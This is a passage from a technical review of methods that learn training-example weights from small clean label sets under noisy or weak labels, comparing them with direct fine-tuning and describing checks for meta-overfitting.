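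Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser. A randomly weighted batch of 100 has an effective sample size of only about 32, so each step is noisier and individual labels are harder to memorise. That is enough when the errors are random. A picture of a dog then has a 60% chance of the label "dog" and only about a 4% chance of each wrong label, so a model that can't memorise exceptions learns the right answer. When every error names the same class, that one wrong label has a 40% chance, and random weights reached only 69.51% on CIFAR-10. Learned weights did 17 points better, so the clean images must have contributed information in that case.

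The CIFAR-100 results are less clear. With random noise, learned weights were 3.3 points ahead of random weights, but the confidence interval for learned weights was ±2.06. With one-class noise, random weights have the same entry, including the confidence interval, as a method that is given each class's true error rate, so one of the two entries is probably a copying mistake.

Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the learned weights were random. Under one-class noise, Ren and colleagues checked the weights on a batch of new images and found that most of the mislabelled ones had a weight of zero. But learning to reweight also removes part of every batch, so it probably regularises the model even if the weights are wrong. When the noise is random, it could therefore still beat the no-correction baseline by a large margin even if the clean set is too small to learn useful weights from. This weakens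 the evidence in the previous section, where correction never did worse than the baseline in 19 tests on wrong labels. Sixteen of those tests came from Shu and colleagues' experiments with 20% to 60% noise, which didn't include random weights as a control.

### Eight language datasets

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) made the broadest comparison with direct training. It studied *weak labels*, which come from cheap sources such as keyword lists. For example, one rule labels a film review positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". The eight English datasets covered news topics, film and business reviews, question types, relations between words or chemicals, and names of people and places. The weak labels' accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% across the six classification datasets.

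All the methods started from RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. In the first comparison, Zhu and colleagues used the full clean validation sets, which had between about 200 and 12,000 examples. They tested learning to reweight, Meta-Weight-Net, Meta Label Correction and three methods that don't learn example weights from clean data. Training directly on the validation set, without any weak labels, beat all six methods in all but one case.

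The experimental conditions favoured the other methods. Zhu and colleagues tuned those methods' settings on the clean validation set and used it to decide when to stop training. For direct training, they used the same settings for every dataset and always trained for 6,000 steps.

They then reduced the clean set to between 5 and 50 examples per class, or between 50 and 500 sentences for the two datasets about names. This test did not include Meta-Weight-Net. The detailed comparison is with COSINE, one of the strongest methods, which retrains a model on its own confident predictions and uses the clean examples only for tuning and for deciding when to stop training.

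COSINE was ahead with the smallest clean sets. With ten examples per class, LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a few added parameters, was better on three of the four text classification datasets. For two-class reviews, that is 20 clean reviews. On news topics, COSINE led LoRA by about one point even at 20 examples per class, although another form of fine-tuning beat COSINE. On the relation datasets, direct training needed 10 to 20 examples per class to get ahead. For recognizing names, it was ahead with 50 sentences on one dataset but needed 400 on the other. The comparison with learning to reweight followed the same general pattern.

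The weak-label methods also improved with more clean examples, but most of their curves flattened at around 30 per class, while direct training kept improving.

### Fine-tuning after each method

Training on weak labels can also be combined with training on clean ones. Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the weak labels in three ways (with equal weights, with learning to reweight and with COSINE) and then fine-tuned each model on the clean examples for 6,000 steps.

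With five clean examples per class, fine-tuning helped the equal-weight model most. Learning to reweight gained less, and its score fell on business reviews and on one of the datasets about names. After fine-tuning, the equal-weight model was comparable to or better than the other two on every dataset. Zhu and colleagues suggest that learning to reweight had already extracted most of the useful information in the clean examples. If so, the learned weights did reflect the clean set, but they helped no more than fine-tuning, which is simpler.

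It was also cheaper. Training on the news dataset took 0.2 hours with equal weights and 2.0 hours with learning to reweight.

With 50 clean examples per class, the weak labels themselves had little value. On six of the eight datasets, training on them before fine-tuning improved the result by less than one point over using the clean examples alone.

Zhu and colleagues found that training on the weak labels first and the clean ones afterwards worked better, in most cases, than adding the clean examples to the weakly labelled data or filling half of every batch with clean examples. So adding the clean set to the training data, as Ren and colleagues recommend, may not be the best way to learn from it directly.

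Another test by Zhu and colleagues helps explain why fine-tuning works so well here. They varied the share of clean examples whose correct label matched the weak one. Performance was best at around 50% and fell substantially above 70%, so the useful examples were those the rules had mislabelled. Keyword rules make the same mistake on every similar text, as with the sarcastic reviews above, so the weakly labelled data may contain few correct examples to upweight. Random label noise leaves many. This may partly explain why their results disagree with the earlier ones on photographs, though the two also differ in pre-training.

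### A reply with harder tasks

*Stronger Than You Think* (2025) argues that Zhu and colleagues tested weak labels on tasks that were too easy. It introduces the BOXWRENCH benchmark, which has more classes, more uneven class sizes and subjects that require specialist knowledge. Several rules vote on each text, and a statistical model combines the votes into one label.

The benchmark compares a model trained only on the clean labels, one trained only on the weak labels, and one trained on the weak labels and then the clean ones. Weak labels count as useful if either model that uses them does significantly better than the model trained only on clean labels.

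On two of the datasets, direct training needed more than 1,000 clean labels to catch up. On another, Claude9, it didn't catch up at any size tested. Weak labels can therefore remain useful well beyond the point that Zhu and colleagues found.

Part of the gap may come from how the two papers count clean labels. A thousand labels in a task with 50 classes is 20 per class, which is within the range where direct training caught up in the earlier experiments. The specialist subjects may also matter, because a general language model has learned less about them and needs more examples.

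The benchmark doesn't test learning to reweight, Meta-Weight-Net or any other method that learns weights from a clean set. Its results support keeping the weak labels, but one of the methods that succeeded is the one Zhu and colleagues recommend, which is to train on the weak labels and then fine-tune. Neither paper gives a reason to prefer learned weights to that method.

### Why pre-training changes the comparison

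A network that starts from random parameters has to learn what edges, textures and shapes look like before it can recognise a dog. A hundred photographs are far too few for that, so training on the clean images alone gave 15.90% accuracy in the experiment by Ren and colleagues, where guessing gives 10%. A network can learn these basics from photographs with noisy labels, even if many of the labels are wrong, or from pre-training on other data.

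In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) trained a large network on about 300 million web images and then fine-tuned it on a few images from each new task. With ten clean images per class, it reached 97.0% on CIFAR-10 and 82.6% on CIFAR-100. The method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, which learns both example weights and new labels, reached 95.9% and 80.2% with the same number of clean images and 40% random label noise in the rest. Direct training on the clean images was slightly better, and it did not use the noisy CIFAR images.

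The pre-trained network was much larger and had been trained on far more pictures, so the comparison isn't controlled. About 20% of the labels on those pictures were wrong. Noisy data therefore helped here too, but it was general data that didn't have to be collected again for each task.

A simple model shows how much the starting features matter. Suppose two classes follow normal distributions in $d$ dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 4 apart. The classifier assigns each new example to the nearer class average. With $k$ clean examples per class, its accuracy is roughly

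$$\Phi\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{4+d/(2k)}}\right).$$

A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, so $d=3{,}072$ for raw images. For the features of a pre-trained network, we assume $d=20$. The comparison case is the same classifier with 5,000 training examples per class and 40% of the labels swapped at random.

| Training data | 3,072 dimensions | 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clean examples per class | 62% | 96% |
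| 5,000 noisy examples per class, equal weights | 88% | 98% |

With raw images, training on the noisy data scores 26 points higher than training on the clean examples, so it makes sense to use the noisy data and to learn which examples to trust. With better features, the difference is only about two points. The noisy data also reach 98% without any weighting, close to the best possible 97.7%, so learned weights can improve the result very little. This depends on the errors being random, because errors that follow a rule don't average out however many examples there are.

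Experiments with language models support the idea that pre-training protects against wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues repeated their training with versions of RoBERTa pre-trained on only 1 million or 10 million words. These models fitted the weak labels better than the correct ones throughout training. The full RoBERTa, although trained only on weak labels, predicted the correct labels better at first and drifted towards the weak ones later. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds the same pattern in simulations. A model outperformed its unreliable teacher only if pre-training had brought it close enough to the correct solution, and long training eventually made it copy the teacher's errors. Early stopping therefore remains important, and it also needs some clean labels.

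### Large language models

The amount of clean data that direct training needs also depends on the size of the model. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) looked for the best way to spend a fixed budget on labels for two-class tasks. They assumed that a clean label costs one dollar and a weak label from a small language model costs ten cents. They trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones.

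| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

At the smallest of these budgets, buying 650 weak labels worked better than buying 65 clean ones. Zhu and colleagues had a more favourable result for small clean sets, finding that 20 clean reviews could be enough. Here, the tasks were harder and the clean labels had to be worth their cost. Larger models needed fewer clean labels. On a set of exam questions, 1,024 clean examples didn't reliably elicit the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but 256 elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, though other differences in OpenAI's training may have contributed.

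*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) comes closer to learning example weights than Mallen and Belrose did, because it uses clean labels to decide which weak labels to keep. A small language model answers questions, and a separate network learns from the small model's internal activations to predict whether each answer is correct. A larger model then trains on the answers predicted most likely to be correct. In one test, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% after training on the selected ones and 81.2% after training on correct labels.

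Clean labels were clearly valuable as a filter here, but the network learned from a large labelled dataset rather than a tiny one, and the filter then worked on other datasets of multiple-choice questions without any clean labels from them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also don't list a baseline in which a larger model is trained directly on the labelled dataset, so their results don't show which use of those labels is better.

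Not all recent work on learned weights includes this control. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that learned weights beat equal weights in every environment it tested, for language models in multi-turn conversations. Such a comparison measures the benefit of the weighting fairly only if the equal-weight model can also train on the validation examples. In its instruction-following experiment, *ScaleBiO* adds 1,200 examples in the style of the target task to the equal-weight model's training data, which makes the comparison fairer.

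Random selection is also a hard baseline to beat. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that use a small set of examples from the target task to choose training data for language models. One method, LESS, compares gradients much as the alignment score does. The data it chose gave the lowest loss on the target examples, but this didn't always lead to better test performance. Random subsets often matched or beat popular selection methods, especially when the subsets were large, and in some cases even the best methods failed to improve on the model before further training.

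## How to detect and reduce the overfitting

Measuring meta-overfitting requires clean labels, so someone with only a few dozen can measure it only roughly, though some useful checks need no further labels. Most of the remedies come from experiments with 1,000 or more guiding examples, and several replace the tiny clean set instead of making better use of it.

### Holding back part of the clean set

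The direct check is to learn the example weights from one part of the clean set and watch whether the loss on the rest starts to rise.

This check is weak with so few examples. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ random examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 9 percentage points for $p=0.8$ and $n=20$. If the model gets 16 of the 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points for $p=0.8$ takes 400 examples.

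Comparing two stages of one run on the same 20 examples is a little more precise, because only examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If one in ten examples is like this, the standard error of the difference is still about 7 points. Meta-Weight-Net lost 4.5 to 11.7 points between its best and last epochs in the experiments described earlier, and a fall of that size could easily go undetected with 20 examples. Choosing the epoch with the best score also reintroduces selection by chance. Among ten models with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best one scores 90% or more on 20 examples nine times out of ten.

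Holding back 20 of 30 clean examples leaves ten to guide the weights, which makes the random error in the alignment scores about 1.7 times as large. Cross-validation makes better use of the examples by splitting the 30 into three groups and training three times, each time guiding with two groups and testing on the third. All 30 then serve as test examples and the standard error falls to about 7 points, but training takes three times as much compute.

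If the wrong labels are random, a large held-out set with noisy labels can be a better judge than 20 clean examples. Suppose that random errors replace a share $\eta$ of the labels with a class drawn from all $K$ classes. A model with accuracy $A$ then agrees with the noisy labels on a fraction

$$(1-\eta)A+\frac{\eta}{K}$$

of the examples. With ten classes, $\eta=0.4$ and 5,000 held-out examples, this gives $A$ with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Even if $\eta$ is unknown, the more accurate model has the higher expected agreement. But this fails when the errors follow a rule, as in the earlier example where the model that called too many pictures "cat" agreed better with the noisy labels.

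### Checks that need no extra clean labels

Effective sample size can be computed from the weights alone, and Du, Zhao and Li track it throughout training. A natural reference is the number of correctly labelled examples, which is about 60 in a batch of 100 when 40% of the labels are wrong. Learning to reweight will usually give a lower value, since even random weights give about 32, but a fall to five or ten suggests that the weights have collapsed onto a few examples. Well-spread weights can still overfit the clean set, so this check doesn't replace the others.

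Redrawing the clean set and comparing the results shows how much the weights depend on the particular clean examples. Someone with 30 clean labels can split them into two halves, score the same training examples with each half at the same point in training, and correlate the two sets of scores. This needs no extra training run. In the earlier case, correct examples have a true score of $0.2\sigma$, mislabelled ones have $-0.2\sigma$, and 40% of the labels are wrong. If the errors in the scores are independent, the expected correlation is 0.37 for halves of 15 and 0.95 for halves of 500. The Spearman–Brown formula $2r/(1+r)$ uses the correlation $r$ between halves to estimate the correlation between two full clean sets, which is 0.54 for sets of 30.

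It is best to do this early, before the clean examples have influenced the model, and to average over several splits. A high correlation is only partly reassuring, because both halves share any bias from how the clean set was collected.

Another check is to plant errors by changing the labels of a few hundred training examples at random, then see whether those examples lose weight. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example has a higher weight than a randomly chosen mislabelled one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. If 40% of the other labels are already wrong, even perfect weights give an AUC of at most about 0.8 when the planted errors are compared with all the other examples.

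Ghosh and Lan could calculate the AUC exactly because they had added all the errors themselves. With 1,000 clean guiding images, Meta-Weight-Net reached an AUC of 0.97 on CIFAR-10 with 40% random noise. On CIFAR-100, with 30% of each class's labels changed to one other class, its AUC was only 0.51. Randomly added errors are therefore an easy test, and weights that pass it may still miss systematic mistakes.

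Every experiment should include the equal-weight and random-weight controls, along with fine-tuning on the clean labels. Shuffling the learned weights within each batch before the real update is a stricter control than random weights, because it keeps their effective sample size and changes only which examples receive which weights. If accuracy stays the same after shuffling, the choice of examples did not improve it.

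### Giving the weights less freedom

Du, Zhao and Li point out that a weight estimated from a single training example has high variance. The alternatives are to compute all the weights with one network, as Meta-Weight-Net does, or to learn one weight per group, such as all the examples from one website, annotator or class.

Averaging the alignment scores over a group removes the part of the error that is specific to each example, so a picture can't gain weight merely because it resembles one clean picture. The average keeps any error that the whole group shares, so an unlucky clean set can still lower the weight of a good source. Group weights also can't filter out individual bad examples within a group. They make the most sense when some sources are much worse than others.

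Meta-Weight-Net had mixed results with five or ten clean images per class. For group weights, the closest result comes from Ren and colleagues' class-weighting rule, which used the true error rates instead of learning them from clean examples.

One can also average the learned weights with equal weights. In the earlier case with a correct 1 and a corrupted 3, this has the following effect on the average squared error:

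| Clean values | Learned weights | Average of learned and equal | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1 |

In a calculation for a model with one parameter, averaging the learned weights with uniform weights works better than using either alone when there are four clean values. With 20, the learned weights are accurate enough that averaging makes the result worse. In a large network, averaging also gives every mislabelled example a positive weight, so training has to stop early.

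Slower weight updates protect against collapse but can make training take about 1,000 times as long. The evidence described earlier comes from linear models, not from large networks guided by a few dozen clean images.

### Better inputs for the weighting network

Because the loss alone can't separate mislabelled pictures from difficult ones, Du, Zhao and Li give their weighting network several kinds of information about each training picture:

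- its similarity to its three nearest neighbours among the training and clean pictures, and how many of the nearest training pictures share its label
- its distance from the average training picture and the average clean picture of its class
- how a separate classifier learned it, including how often that classifier got it right and later got it wrong
- its class, and whether it is real or synthetic.

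They compared these inputs with simpler ones, using the full clean set and a batch size of 1,024. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The average covers seven results, and the last three columns show the three that changed most.

| Input to the weighting network | Average | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS, trained on photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 68.26 | 70.13 | 78.52 | 60.08 |
| Training loss | 69.85 | 72.63 | 78.28 | 63.45 |
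| Features from the classifier | 71.77 | 80.60 | 83.39 | 67.82 |
| The full set of inputs | 73.75 | 81.81 | 85.01 | 71.16 |

Using the full set of inputs was 3.9 points better than using the loss alone, and the three results shown account for 86% of that difference. The classifier's own features, which take no extra work to design, gave about half the improvement.

For a tiny clean set, the most promising inputs are those that don't use clean pictures, such as the number of a picture's nearest training neighbours that share its label. Suppose that random errors replace 40% of the labels with one of ten classes, and that a picture's three nearest neighbours all truly belong to its class. The chance that no neighbour shares the picture's label is then 5% if the picture is correctly labelled and 88% if it is mislabelled. If all the wrong labels are "cat", the figures for dogs are 6% and 22%,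 so this input is much less informative about systematic errors.

The complete method, which uses these inputs and large batches, also beat training without selection when it had five clean images per class. Du, Zhao and Li compared the different inputs only with the full clean set, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the inputs.

### Stopping the weight updates

In the analysis by Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, the weights settle at 0 or 1 early in training and become unreliable once the model fits the clean examples. This suggests stopping the weight updates when the clean loss levels off and then continuing to train with fixed weights.

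How to freeze the example weights depends on the method. Learning to Reweight discards its weights after each batch, so one would have to record an average weight for every training example. With Meta-Weight-Net, one has to freeze the weights themselves, because freezing only the curve that maps loss to weight would still give a mislabelled example more weight as its loss fell.

Fixed weights keep any mistakes they already have. Freezing the weights also addresses only the fading signal; during meta-overfitting, the clean loss levels off too late to give a warning. The difference between Meta-Weight-Net's best and last epochs shows how much stopping at a good point might help, but Zhang and colleagues did not test fixed weights.

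### Feature similarity in place of the meta-gradient

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed a rule that drops the bilevel step. It compares training and clean images using their features from the layer just before the output.

The rule first subtracts the average clean feature vector from every feature vector. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the resulting vectors for training picture $i$ and clean picture $j$, and let $s_{i,c}$ be the average of $K_{ij}$ over the clean pictures in class $c$. The rule then subtracts the second-largest of these class averages, $s_i^{(2)}$, so that only the most similar class keeps a positive average. The weight changes in the direction

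$$d_i=\sum_j\big(\lambda_+\mathbf 1[y_i=y_j]-\lambda_-\mathbf 1[y_i\neq y_j]\big)\big(K_{ij}-s_i^{(2)}\big),$$

where $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ set how much matching and non-matching labels count. Finally, the rule adds a small multiple of $d_i$ to the weight and keeps the result between 0 and 1. (The paper prints a minus sign in this last step, which would lower the weights of correctly labelled pictures. Its own theory requires a plus.)

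With $n$ clean pictures in each of $C$ classes and the suggested values $\lambda_+=1$ and $\lambda_-=1/(C-1)$, the rule becomes much simpler. The class averages $s_{i,c}$ add up to zero because of the first subtraction, so $s_i^{(2)}$ cancels and

$$d_i=\frac{nC}{C-1}\,s_{i,y_i}.$$

A picture therefore gains weight if its average similarity to the clean pictures with its label is positive. Suppose a picture of a dog has average similarities of 0.7 to dogs, −0.1 to cats and −0.6 to horses. It gains weight if labelled "dog" and loses weight if labelled "cat" or "horse". With ten classes that include trucks and ships, its similarity to cats may be positive, and then it gains weight even if labelled "cat". Lowering $\lambda_-$ makes the rule stricter. At $\lambda_-=0$, a picture can gain weight only if its label names the most similar class. Zhang and colleagues recommend adjusting the two values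 gradually during training.

This rule suits a small clean set in one respect, because its signal doesn't depend on the model's errors on the clean pictures and so needn't fade when the model fits them. But the rule needs good features. For two classes of equal size, the simplified rule raises a picture's weight exactly when the picture is closer to the clean average of its labelled class than to that of the other class. The earlier formula for classifying by the nearer average then gives the chance that the rule is right about a picture. With 15 clean pictures per class, this chance is 97% for 20 pre-trained features and 65% for 3,072 raw pixel values. Thirty clean pictures might therefore be enough for a pre-trained network, but not for one that starts from random parameters.

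The rule reached 92.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% random noise and 65.4% on CIFAR-100 with 50% random noise. It beat Meta-Weight-Net's best epoch in all six noise settings, by 1.1 to 19.8 points. On Clothing1M it reached 74.16%, compared with 68.94% for equal weights. All of these experiments used 2,000 clean examples. Most of the competing methods had no clean labels, so the comparison with them partly measures the value of having clean labels.

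### A larger guiding set with noisy labels

A tiny clean set has accurate labels but too few of them. Ghosh and Lan show that a set with noisy labels can also be used to learn the weights if the loss on that set is *symmetric*, meaning that the losses for all $K$ possible labels add up to the same constant for any prediction. Mean absolute error is symmetric. If the model gives label $y$ a probability of $u_y$, the loss is $2(1-u_y)$, and these losses add up to $2(K-1)$ over all labels. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum grows without limit as the model becomes more confident.

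Suppose that random errors replace a share $\eta$ of the guiding labels with a class drawn uniformly from all $K$. The expected gradient for one guiding example is then

$$(1-\eta)\nabla\ell(y)+\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\nabla\ell(c)=(1-\eta)\nabla\ell(y),$$

because the gradient of a constant is zero. The noise shortens the average meta-gradient without changing its direction. The model itself can still train with cross-entropy, and the errors in the training labels can be of any kind.

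Because the signal is shorter, matching one clean label takes $1/(1-\eta)^2$ noisy ones, or 2.8 when $\eta=0.4$, if the spread of the scores stays about the same. A thousand such noisy labels are then as informative as about 360 clean ones. In the earlier calculation with a ratio $|\mu|/\sigma$ of 0.1, an alignment score had the wrong sign 29% of the time with 30 clean examples. With 1,000 noisy examples at this noise rate, that falls to about 3%.

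Ghosh and Lan trained Meta-Weight-Net with 1,000 guiding images. When the guiding labels were noisy, they had the same kind of errors as the training labels. "Two-class" noise changes a label to one of two specific other classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent with 40% noise.

| Guiding labels | Guiding loss | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-10, two-class | CIFAR-100, two-class |
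|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Cross-entropy | 90.35 | 70.39 | 87.04 | 57.38 |
| Noisy | Cross-entropy | 88.80 | 62.95 | 87.92 | 56.46 |
| Noisy | Mean absolute error | 90.80 | 70.76 | 85.38 | 57.41 |

With random noise, using noisy validation labels with mean absolute error as the loss worked as well as using clean labels. The guarantee doesn't cover two-class noise, where the choice of loss made a less consistent difference.

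High accuracy does not necessarily mean that the learned weights are good. In one of their experiments, on CIFAR-10 with 20% two-class noise, guiding the weights with noisy labels and cross-entropy gave 90.67% accuracy, slightly more than clean guidance. But the AUC never rose above 0.25 during training, so mislabelled examples usually had higher weights than correct ones. The accuracy was about 14 points above the no-correction baseline of 76.83%, which came from Shu and colleagues' earlier experiments with somewhat different training settings. Weights that favour wrong labels are unlikely to explain that gain, so other differences in training probably explain much of it.

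Whether to replace a tiny clean set with a larger noisy one depends on the kind of errors in the noisy set. A larger guiding set averages out random mistakes, but not the mistakes of a keyword rule that labelled both the training and the guiding examples. Ghosh and Lan compared noisy guidance with 1,000 clean labels, which are a much stronger alternative than a few dozen.

### Guidance from the training data itself

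Zhang and Pfister (2021), in *Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data*, choose guiding examples from the noisy training set by selecting those whose loss falls most after the look-ahead step. This favours neither examples the model already fits, whose loss is already low, nor mislabelled examples, whose loss tends to fall slowly early in training. Their method averages this fall over time, updates its selection every epoch and draws guiding batches with equal numbers from each class.

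With 40% random noise, the method reached 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.2% on CIFAR-100. It also replaces labels with the model's own predictions and trains on blended images, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the guiding examples. The related method described earlier, which learns weights and new labels from one clean image per class, reached 94.5% and 75.1%. With 80% noise, the difference was much larger. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 82.8% without clean labels and 87.9% with ten, and on CIFAR-100 it was 46.7% without clean labels and 62.1% with 100. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that a few clean labels help most when the noise is severe.

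*CLID-MU* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses no labels in the guiding loss. For each pair of pictures in a batch, it compares the similarity of the model's internal features with the similarity of its predicted class probabilities, and the loss is low when the two agree. The method assumes that pictures with similar features usually belong to the same class, and that memorising wrong labels disturbs this pattern.

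They tested it in Meta-Weight-Net against other kinds of guidance, using 1,000 guiding images each time. For each run, they averaged the predictions of the five saved models with the lowest loss on the guiding images, so they did not use clean test labels to choose the models. The table shows the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Guidance | CIFAR-10, 60% random | CIFAR-100, 60% random | CIFAR-100, 40% class-specific |
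|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 87.11 | 66.00 | 64.73 |
| Noisy labels, cross-entropy | 46.09 | 9.39 | 16.09 |
| Low-loss examples, presumed clean | 87.52 | 64.34 | 64.12 |
| Noisy labels, mean absolute error | 87.29 | 64.41 | 65.08 |
| No labels | 87.27 | 65.98 | 67.66 |

Guidance without labels performed as well as guidance from 1,000 clean labels under random noise, and almost three points better under class-specific noise. On Clothing1M, where the label errors are natural, it reached 72.93% accuracy, almost the same as the 72.85% reached with mean absolute error.

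The very low figures for cross-entropy with noisy labels come mostly from choosing the wrong models. The same method reached 63.06% at its best epoch on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise. The guiding examples came from the training set, so the models with the lowest guiding loss were probably those that had memorised the wrong labels. A guiding loss that works for training can therefore be useless for deciding when to stop.

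Example weights guided by a loss that needs no labels can't overfit to a few dozen clean examples, because the loss can be computed on any number of unlabelled pictures. But the loss can't detect when a model swaps the names of two classes throughout, because the swap doesn't change the similarities between the model's predictions. A small clean set can catch this mistake even when it is too small to guide the weights. For example, a model that calls 90% of dogs "cat" has only a one in 1,000 chance of getting three clean pictures of dogs right.
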